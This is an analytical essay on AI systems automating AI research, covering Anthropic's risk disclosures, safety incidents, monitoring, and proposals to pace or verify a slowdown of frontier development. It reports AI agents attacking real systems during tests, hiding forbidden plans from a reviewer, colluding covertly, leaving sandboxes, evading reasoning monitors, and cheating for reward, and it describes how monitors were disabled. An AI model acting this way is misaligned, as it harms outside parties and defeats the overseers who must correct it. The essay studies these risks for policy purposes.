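Even if AI's contribution to its own development never becomes self-reinforcing, Anthropic may be improving its models faster than it can make them safe. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that the company warned investors in its October 2026 stock market prospectus that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic added that more autonomous AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a further warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

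These warnings are weaker evidence than they sound. Shareholders can sue over a danger omitted from a prospectus, so lawyers tend to list every one they can think of. Risk factors filled 93 of Anthropic's 335 pages and included ordinary ones such as the loss of key staff. Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its early-warning threshold for automated research is stronger evidence, because it is specific and outsiders will eventually be able to check it.

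### What the Responsible Scaling Policy requires

Anthropic meets that threshold if AI doubles the pace at which its models improve. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it means progress in capabilities as a whole, so doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. Under Cotra's assumptions about labour and compute, that would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.2 or 1.3.

Until February the policy also had a lower threshold, which a model crossed if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. For any model that crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model with the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them. The company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross this threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It admitted that ruling out this level of ability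 was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with one that relies mainly on disclosure. The company now publishes safety goals and risk reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic can redact sensitive details from the reports and aims to have credible outsiders review them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can ask for an outside review and approves the reviewers.

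None of these rules forces Anthropic to stop. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, describes the 2023 promise to pause if models outpaced its safety measures as the only commitment that really bound the company. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, TIME reported that the company still promised to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. But Anthropic itself judges whether those conditions are met. It also notes that it can pause whenever it sees fit, as any company can.

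Disclosure helps only if the company knows what is happening inside its own systems. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters didn't run on those contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months, even though no AI had deceived anyone. Agents that change its software every day will give it many more safeguards to keep track of.

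Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report, where it also raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but was less confident in it because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Without those tests, the company has to rely more on the subjective judgement it disliked in February.

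City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers the risk from today's models low but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

### Security tests that reached real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

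In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had evidence that their surroundings were real, but gave it too little weight and recklessly carried on with the task. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the behaviour.

Recklessness is easier to oversee than deception. A reckless agent can do serious damage, but it leaves an accurate record, so people can work out what happened and train the next model differently. Anthropic's finding is fairly reassuring about these four cases, but it doesn't show that Claude never hides anything. In the company's August study of automated safety research, a few Claude agents tried to disguise forbidden plans from an automated reviewer.

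*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating with one another and cooperating covertly before they attacked Hugging Face in July. A monitor that reads one agent's transcript at a time could miss a plan that several agents share.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing AI models, had an incident separate from Anthropic's four. Its testers had given agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, tightening its controls on internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidering how it designs them. By 1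 October it could resume most of its testing.

AISI specializes in testing dangerous capabilities, so if it can lose track of its agents, an ordinary engineering team probably can too. All these incidents also happened during testing, when many safety rules don't yet apply. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several oversight practices, especially now that risks emerge during development. An AI that builds its successor would do all of that work before the new model's release.

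### Models that suspect a test

Newer Claude models went beyond their limits far less often when Anthropic tested them in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Help Net Security reported in November that the rate had fallen to 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out five months after Mythos 5.

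But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI describes a different test that it gave a pre-release version. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Let $a$ be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test. If it misbehaves at a rate $r_s$ when it is suspicious and $r_u$ when it isn't, the testers measure

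$$r = a\,r_s + (1-a)\,r_u$$

In real work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, its behaviour may be closer to $r_u$. In an extreme case, Mythos 5.2 would be no better than Mythos 5 and would still misbehave 39% of the time when it didn't suspect a test, but never when it did. It would then score 3.1% if it were suspicious in 92% of the scenarios, a lower share than the 96% AISI found in its own test.

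Suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Opus 5.5 scored almost the same as Mythos 5.2 while voicing less of it. Considering that a scenario might be a test is also weaker than believing that it is one. The comparison can't settle the matter, because a model can be suspicious without writing it down, but some real improvement is the likelier explanation. Nobody knows how much of that improvement carries over to real work.

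Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In the four security incidents, Claude mistook real systems for part of a simulation and attacked them. A model that often suspects a test might behave carefully when it thinks someone is grading its conduct but take less care when it thinks nothing around it is real. This would be a constant problem for a model doing AI research, since it would move between simulated environments and the company's real training systems.

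Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but models also get better at spotting the remaining differences. In 2025, Anthropic tried a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some cases. This gives testers a rough idea of how much better the model behaved because it suspected a test, provided they have found the right internal activity.

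### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

A company can also monitor what its agents do in real work, which avoids the problem of artificial tests. Earlier this year a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

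METR still concluded that this would be very hard for current models. The researcher had planned in private, while today's agents do much of their planning in text that a monitor can read. If the monitors had seen the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately.

So Anthropic's monitoring works largely because its models think in writing. It would become much weaker if a model could plan without writing the plan down, or could write reasoning that looked innocent. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model was better than its predecessor at evading such monitors in some tests. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on the monitorability of AI systems likewise warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

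A training method that shortens a model's reasoning, or moves it out of readable text, could improve capabilities and cut costs. An AI told to find efficiency gains while designing its successors might therefore adopt it, making every later model harder to monitor. To prevent this, someone would have to require readable reasoning and check for it before accepting the method.

### What people would have to check

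When AI writes, reviews and tests the code that trains a model, people have to oversee the code and also know what went into the training data, how the grading program scores answers, which safety tests the AI left out and who can change the monitors.

An agent cleaning training data might notice that examples in which the model admits ignorance seem to lower a benchmark score, and remove them. The score would rise, and an engineer reviewing the change would see an ordinary filter with no bugs. The successor model would bluff more often, but nobody would find out unless they tested for bluffing or looked at the discarded examples.

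The amount of work to review makes oversight harder. On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to the British prime minister about AI that builds AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to the summary in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), OpenAI's researchers each direct nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. If reviewing an hour of that work takes six minutes, a researcher would need almost five hours a day for review. Without human help, the agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that last several hours.

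The ratio could become far more extreme. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that thousands of researchers work on frontier AI today and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Each person would then be responsible for about a thousand AI researchers and could read almost nothing those AIs wrote.

AI would have to do most of the checking, and copies of one model can share blind spots because they share their training. In the table, each reviewer catches 90% of flaws on its own. The reviewers' mistakes are independent in the middle column, while in the last column 5% of all flaws are invisible to every reviewer.

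| Number of AI reviewers | Flaws missed, independent mistakes | Flaws missed, shared 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A company that tested only one reviewer couldn't tell which column applied to it. If it wrongly assumed that reviewers' misses were independent, its estimate of how many flaws get past all three reviewers would be 50 times too low.

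Reviewers with different weaknesses would help. A competitor's model would probably miss different things, but few companies want to show it their training code. An older, weaker model is less likely to be capable of elaborate deception, but it may not understand the work. Ordinary programs don't share a language model's blind spots, and they can check a specific property, such as whether a faster version of some code gives the same results. They can't tell whether that property is the right one to check, and human reviewers seem most useful for making that choice.

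All this assumes that the flaws are accidental. A reviewer that shared the writer's bad goals might let a flaw through on purpose, and the covert cooperation among OpenAI's agents makes that harder to dismiss.

### What developers could do and governments would need to know

On 30 November, AISI published a *Technical primer* on how AI is being used to build AI. The institute worries that faster progress could outpace the work of measuring capabilities, assessing risks, and developing and testing safeguards. The primer therefore covers actions developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public keep track of that progress.

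Outside reviews of Anthropic are already too slow to protect against a dangerous new model. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, longer than the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. Its two reviews of the August risk report, which covered models as they stood on 15 July, came out on 20 October and 5 November. Mythos 5.1 had gone on sale in September, and Mythos 5.2 followed four days after the second review. These reviews can show whether Anthropic reasons well about risk, but a dangerous model could have helped build its successor before they came out.

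The reviewers' terms have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. By then Anthropic had also announced more access for independent evaluators. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do. Evaluators who are there all year could examine a model during training, which would remove much of the delay.

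American agencies have concentrated on what a company should do when something goes wrong. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten practices for developers that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. Several address problems that the summer's incidents exposed. The agencies recommend that developers validate and secure their monitors as well as run them, keep the evidence, verify containment before letting the agents resume, and notify the government.

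The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. This definition fits an agent that breaks out of a test, but it fits the agent that filtered out admissions of ignorance much less well, because that agent was doing what somebody had asked. A developer could therefore follow the guidance and never report the sort of flaw that would spread from one generation of AI to the next.

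The practices are also voluntary, and AISI says it isn't trying to impose requirements. Governments mostly learn what companies choose to tell them, apart from what they learn through the limited duties in European and Californian law. Toner and colleagues found in January that evidence on the automation of AI research depended on patchy voluntary disclosure. Anthropic's redactions suggest that the most useful evidence is also the most commercially sensitive.

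Companies could report some helpful figures while revealing few secrets, such as how researchers divide their time between doing work and checking it, how often AI agents try to get around controls, and whether safety research is speeding up as much as capabilities research.

Companies could also report how much their monitors miss. To measure this, people who can recognise serious misbehaviour would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If they read 1,000 and found none, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3%. That would still allow for up to 3,000 bad transcripts per million, so a company would need a much larger sample to support a claim that serious misbehaviour is extremely rare.

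### The case for optimism

Recent models did better in the sandbox test while AI was taking over more of Anthropic's research. If misalignment were already compounding from one generation to the next, we would expect the results to get worse. People found the summer's incidents, published accounts of them and changed how they test. This took AISI about two months, which is slow compared with the speed at which a software agent works, but fast for a government body.

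A lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee fewer incidents, though. The sandbox rate fell to about a twelfth of what it had been with Mythos 5, but the number of incidents would stay the same if agents did twelve times as much work. Agent work per researcher at OpenAI rose nearly twelvefold in 2026.

AI can also speed up safety research, which is the more important reason for optimism. Claude agents have already found ways to reduce several kinds of bad behaviour in small models. If a company had the millions of researchers that GovAI imagines, it could assign many of them to safety.

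Whether this would be enough depends on how much of the work needs people. If a safety project has three months of experiments and one month in which people decide whether to believe the results, making the experiments ten times as fast with AI would cut the project from four months to about 1.3. Safety research would then be about three times as fast, which is easily enough to keep up if the pace of capabilities doubled. If capabilities improved ten times as fast, safety research would fall far behind unless people could also judge the results more quickly. They could do that by trusting AI's judgement, but then they would need another way to check whether that judgement was reliable.

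The company must also choose to use its agents and chips for safety. A lab in a close race will be tempted to put most of them into the next model, especially when it has told shareholders that it will lose without self-improvement. Outsiders can't see how Anthropic divides its compute, because it dropped METR's planned check.

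## Whether a slowdown could be agreed and verified

If safety research can't keep up with AI's capabilities, developers could slow the development of those capabilities. Favaro and Clark discuss this at the end of their essay, where Anthropic says the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

### What Anthropic proposed

In June, Anthropic wanted researchers to first build the systems that a pause would need, so that developers could check that the others had stopped and that nobody was using the pause to get ahead in secret. It did not call for an immediate pause, but it expected to slow down or pause if such systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

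Some coverage turned this into a demand for an immediate halt. Fortune's headline on Nolan's article said Anthropic was urging "a global pause on development", and Semafor reported that the company had called for a slowdown in global AI development. PYMNTS's headline, *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*, described the condition correctly. Clark was asking for a way to slow down, not an immediate halt, when he told CNN, according to Quartz, that he was in a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal.

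Favaro and Clark say a meaningful pause would have to include several well-resourced laboratories in several countries, all stopping under the same conditions. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes, questions the essay leaves open. A commentary from the National University of Singapore objects that a pause without exit criteria merely postpones the problem.

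Anthropic could have borrowed from older proposals. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggested using tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and other developers pause related work once they hear about it. They resume after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In one version, all the developers use the same auditor, who could presumably also settle disputes. The trigger is now the weak point, because newer models often infer that they may be in a test.

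A company can pause alone, but Favaro and Clark think this would achieve much less than a joint pause, because another company would take the lead. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the second and twelve months ahead of the fourth. If only the leader pauses, the frontier stops advancing for at most three months. If the top three pause together, it stops for up to twelve. The length of the delay depends on how far behind the best company outside the agreement is, and that company may well be in another country.

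### What inspectors could see and what a company could hide

Training a frontier model takes a large number of specialised chips, data centres to house them and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could start by checking these and work towards the model itself.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and shipments | How much computing power a company or country has | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before anyone kept a register |
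| Satellite images of data centres | Where the large clusters are and when they grow | Chips spread across many small sites |
| Electricity use | How hard a site is working | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Training records | Which models a company trained, and how | Runs that the company left out |

Records are the most informative and the easiest to fake. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to make them harder to fake. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in their memory, and the developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it trained the model. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of the training from one snapshot and check that it produced the next.

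Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run uses 1% of the chips on a register and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they miss it is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. If the run uses only 0.1% of the chips, they have to check about 3,000 to have the same chance of missing it. Random checks of the register can't find chips that aren't on it.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent ways to check on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They thought countries could eventually verify compliance by combining these methods, but much of the technology still had to be built and stress-tested.

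Automation would weaken verification methods that rely on people. A secret project that needs 20 researchers and a hundred thousand AI agents has far fewer potential whistleblowers than one that needs 500 researchers.

How good the inspections must be depends on how much a cheat could gain. Let $G$ be the gain from cheating successfully, $L$ the loss if inspectors notice, and $d$ the chance that they do. Cheating doesn't pay if

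$$d > \frac{G}{G + L}$$

If the gain from cheating undetected equals the loss from being caught, inspectors need to catch more than half of cheats. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need to catch more than 90%. Favaro and Clark call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. An AI agreement might therefore need a much higher detection rate than fishing quotas do.

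### Limits on training runs when AI does the research

Large training runs are the natural target for a limit because they are the easiest to find. But AI that automates research can discover ways to train the same model with less compute, so the same limit on training compute would allow increasingly capable models.

Suppose countries cap training runs at 100 units of compute, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration. After one year, a run at the cap produces a model that used to need 300 units, and after two years, one that used to need 900. To keep capabilities from rising, the countries would have to lower the cap to 33 units after one year and 11 after two. Many more companies can afford 11 units than 100, so inspectors would have to monitor far more sites. If AI doubled the pace of this research, efficiency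 would rise ninefold a year and the cap would have to fall to 11 units in the first year.

The research could also continue during a complete ban on large runs. AI agents searching for better algorithms can run on the same chips that serve customers, and electricity readings don't show which work the chips are doing. A company could obey the ban, accumulate a year's worth of compute multipliers and use them all as soon as it ended.

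This is less of a problem if researchers need experiments close to the size of a frontier model, because a ban on large runs would also block those experiments. Verification therefore depends partly on whether AI labour can replace compute, which is still unresolved. If it can, an agreement would have to restrict what companies ask their agents to do, and inspectors could check that only from inside the company.

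### The comparison with the INF Treaty

Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as evidence that verification is possible in principle. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each country sent inspectors to the other's bases and stationed some permanently outside one of the other's missile plants.

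The INF Treaty is good evidence that bitter rivals will sometimes accept intrusive inspections. Favaro and Clark say such regimes took decades to build. That is true if we count the earlier arms agreements, but the INF talks took only about six years.

A pause in AI would be much harder to verify. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding one was enough to prove a violation. AI chips would stay legal during a pause, and inspectors would have to judge what companies were using them for. A country also needs time to rebuild missiles it has destroyed, whereas a company that has kept its chips and code can restart a training run almost immediately.

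The way the treaty ended is also discouraging. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it by testing a banned missile. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The treaty had a commission to discuss complaints but no judge with the power to decide them. A pause in AI would be worthless if the parties spent five years arguing about whether someone had cheated, so Favaro and Clark are right to insist on an adjudicator.

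The NUS commentary argues that the nuclear comparison counts against a pause, because arms control managed the deployment of weapons and never paused physics research. This is mostly right, but countries have restricted the development of weapons as well. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on how to tell these from earthquakes. An AI agreement could similarly start with the largest training runs, but it would leave out the automated research that worries Anthropic most.

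### Amodei's call to slow down

The Anthropic Institute promised in June to discuss these questions with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and to publish the results. In July, staff from several competing AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and neither did the essay.

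Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

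Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. People inside a company can see what its agents are working on, which chip counts and satellite images don't show. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

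The second step needs government help because, as Amodei notes, some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back products, and a pact to delay better models could look like a cartel.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown* reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the company that was winning the race.

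### A 14-day wait and a six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with more definite numbers, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Anthropic would also begin a small experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

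A two-week wait will hardly slow Anthropic down, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, the work they do in 14 days with the old model would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. By the same calculation, they would lose ten days in a 60-day wait. A 90-day wait would be more disruptive. Recent versions of Mythos have come out 10 to 12 weeks apart, so each model would have a successor before Anthropic could use it for this research.

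The wait is more useful as time for testing, because evaluators could find a flaw before the model influences its successor. But fourteen days is very short for testing, since METR's autumn assessment took eleven weeks. Like Olson's proposal, the rule depends on separating capabilities research from everything else.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic also put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, more than 100 staff are moving to safety work, and Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is a significant delay in a race where models come out every few months. But Amodei thinks one or two extra years would make a large difference, and Anthropic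 would need eight or nine such delays to gain even one year.

Investors didn't seem worried. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though we can't infer from one morning's trading how investors would react to a year's delay.

Amodei's second essay also weakens the offer Anthropic made in June, when it said it expected to pause if its competitors verifiably did. Five months later, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. One can reconcile the two statements, because Favaro and Clark were describing a temporary pause under conditions that don't exist yet. But a rival deciding whether to trust the June offer would have good reason to ask whether Anthropic's chief executive still stands by it.

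### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a yardstick. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes perplexity as a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

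Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model gave to the $i$-th text fragment before seeing it. Over $N$ fragments, the model's loss $L$ and its perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability is a minimum perplexity.

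OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports, from Pachocki's post, that loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7) and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1). The two losses differ by only 0.23, so a measurement error of 0.02 would be nearly a tenth of the difference between an early chatbot and a model that does original mathematics.

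A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute, because perplexity also falls when better algorithms get more out of the same chips. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this point, noting that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A perplexity limit wouldn't need lowering every year, as a compute limit would.

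Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could game it, and that limiting it would lead them to use more reinforcement learning. Loss is measured straight after pre-training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and carry out tasks. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, a difference due entirely to later training.

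Kaplan warns that relying more on reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous path. That seems plausible, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, and several of Anthropic's agents have already learned to get them by cheating.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 6.9 points a year, while the best open models' scores rose 13.3 points a year. If the result applies to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75% of its current speed).

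Halving the speed of Anthropic's progress would bring the company back to about its earlier pace, since METR estimated that its progress had roughly doubled in speed. But Ivanov's data come from a period when companies could improve their models in both stages of training. With a cap on perplexity, they would put much more effort into the later stage, so progress would probably slow by less than half.

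Kaplan also points out that each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic isn't equivalent to a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI. An outside body could probably fix this by testing every company's model on the same secret collection of text. Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and the choice made little difference to his result.

Cheating is harder to rule out. Ivanov describes a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct text fragments zero probability, but it could be as capable as any other model. A company could do something similar but less obvious to make a strong model look weak. Inspectors would need access to the model and its training code to notice. Neither of OpenAI's posts names an outside body to do this, though Kaplan's reply does mention embedded evaluators.

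Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost". Together with Anthropic's delay, this is some evidence that competition doesn't make it impossible for one company to slow down. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so the company also had its own reasons to stop and check.

### The objection that rivals would gain

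Favaro and Clark accept that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, the race can't slow down at all, and Anthropic is proposing an extremely complex process of AI arms control. Critics of a slowdown worry most about China, since an American law or a promise among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories.

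This objection is strong against a long pause by American companies alone but weak against short delays. A company eight months ahead of its Chinese competitors would still lead by more than six months after a six-week delay, but a one-year pause would leave it four months behind. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's answer is that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, mainly tighter controls on exports of AI chips.

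Export controls would help slow China but might make an agreement with it harder. China would have to open its data centres to inspectors while the United States denied it chips for them. Many Chinese readers already suspect Anthropic of trying to preserve an American lead, as the Soviet Union suspected the United States of doing with the Baruch Plan. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies isn't enough for risks on this scale. It wants a United Nations process on verification that draws on arms control and gives the countries most exposed to the risks a central role in setting standards.

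The American and Chinese governments have at least started talking. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would let either side raise a suspicion before acting on it, though it would not verify or limit what the other side does.

### The objection that Anthropic should stop now

Other critics think Anthropic is using the difficulty of a global agreement as an excuse. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50, and that the only safe choice was to stop the car. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) revised the proposed speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes, optimistically in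 his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level, so waiting 14 days in each generation would add at most 84 days. A physicist quoted by the Associated Press in September also thought Anthropic should stop now.

As with Olson's proposal, nobody knows whether the world would be safer if only Anthropic stopped, so Häggström's argument better supports stopping every company.

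An American court could stop several leading developers at once, without a treaty and without waiting for any of them to go first. To do so, a judge would have to rule that developing the most advanced models was unlawful because of the risks, which company leaders such as Amodei have themselves described.

The court could also demand documents and punish a company that disobeyed, which is more enforcement than any voluntary agreement offers. But it couldn't stop developers in other countries, and a judge would have to decide which models count as the most advanced and when work on them could resume, questions that Favaro and Clark left open.

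Even if they failed, lawsuits seeking such a ruling could lead companies to publish fewer warnings, because the warnings could be used as evidence in court. Favaro and Clark's essay was useful because Anthropic published figures and fears that it could have kept to itself.
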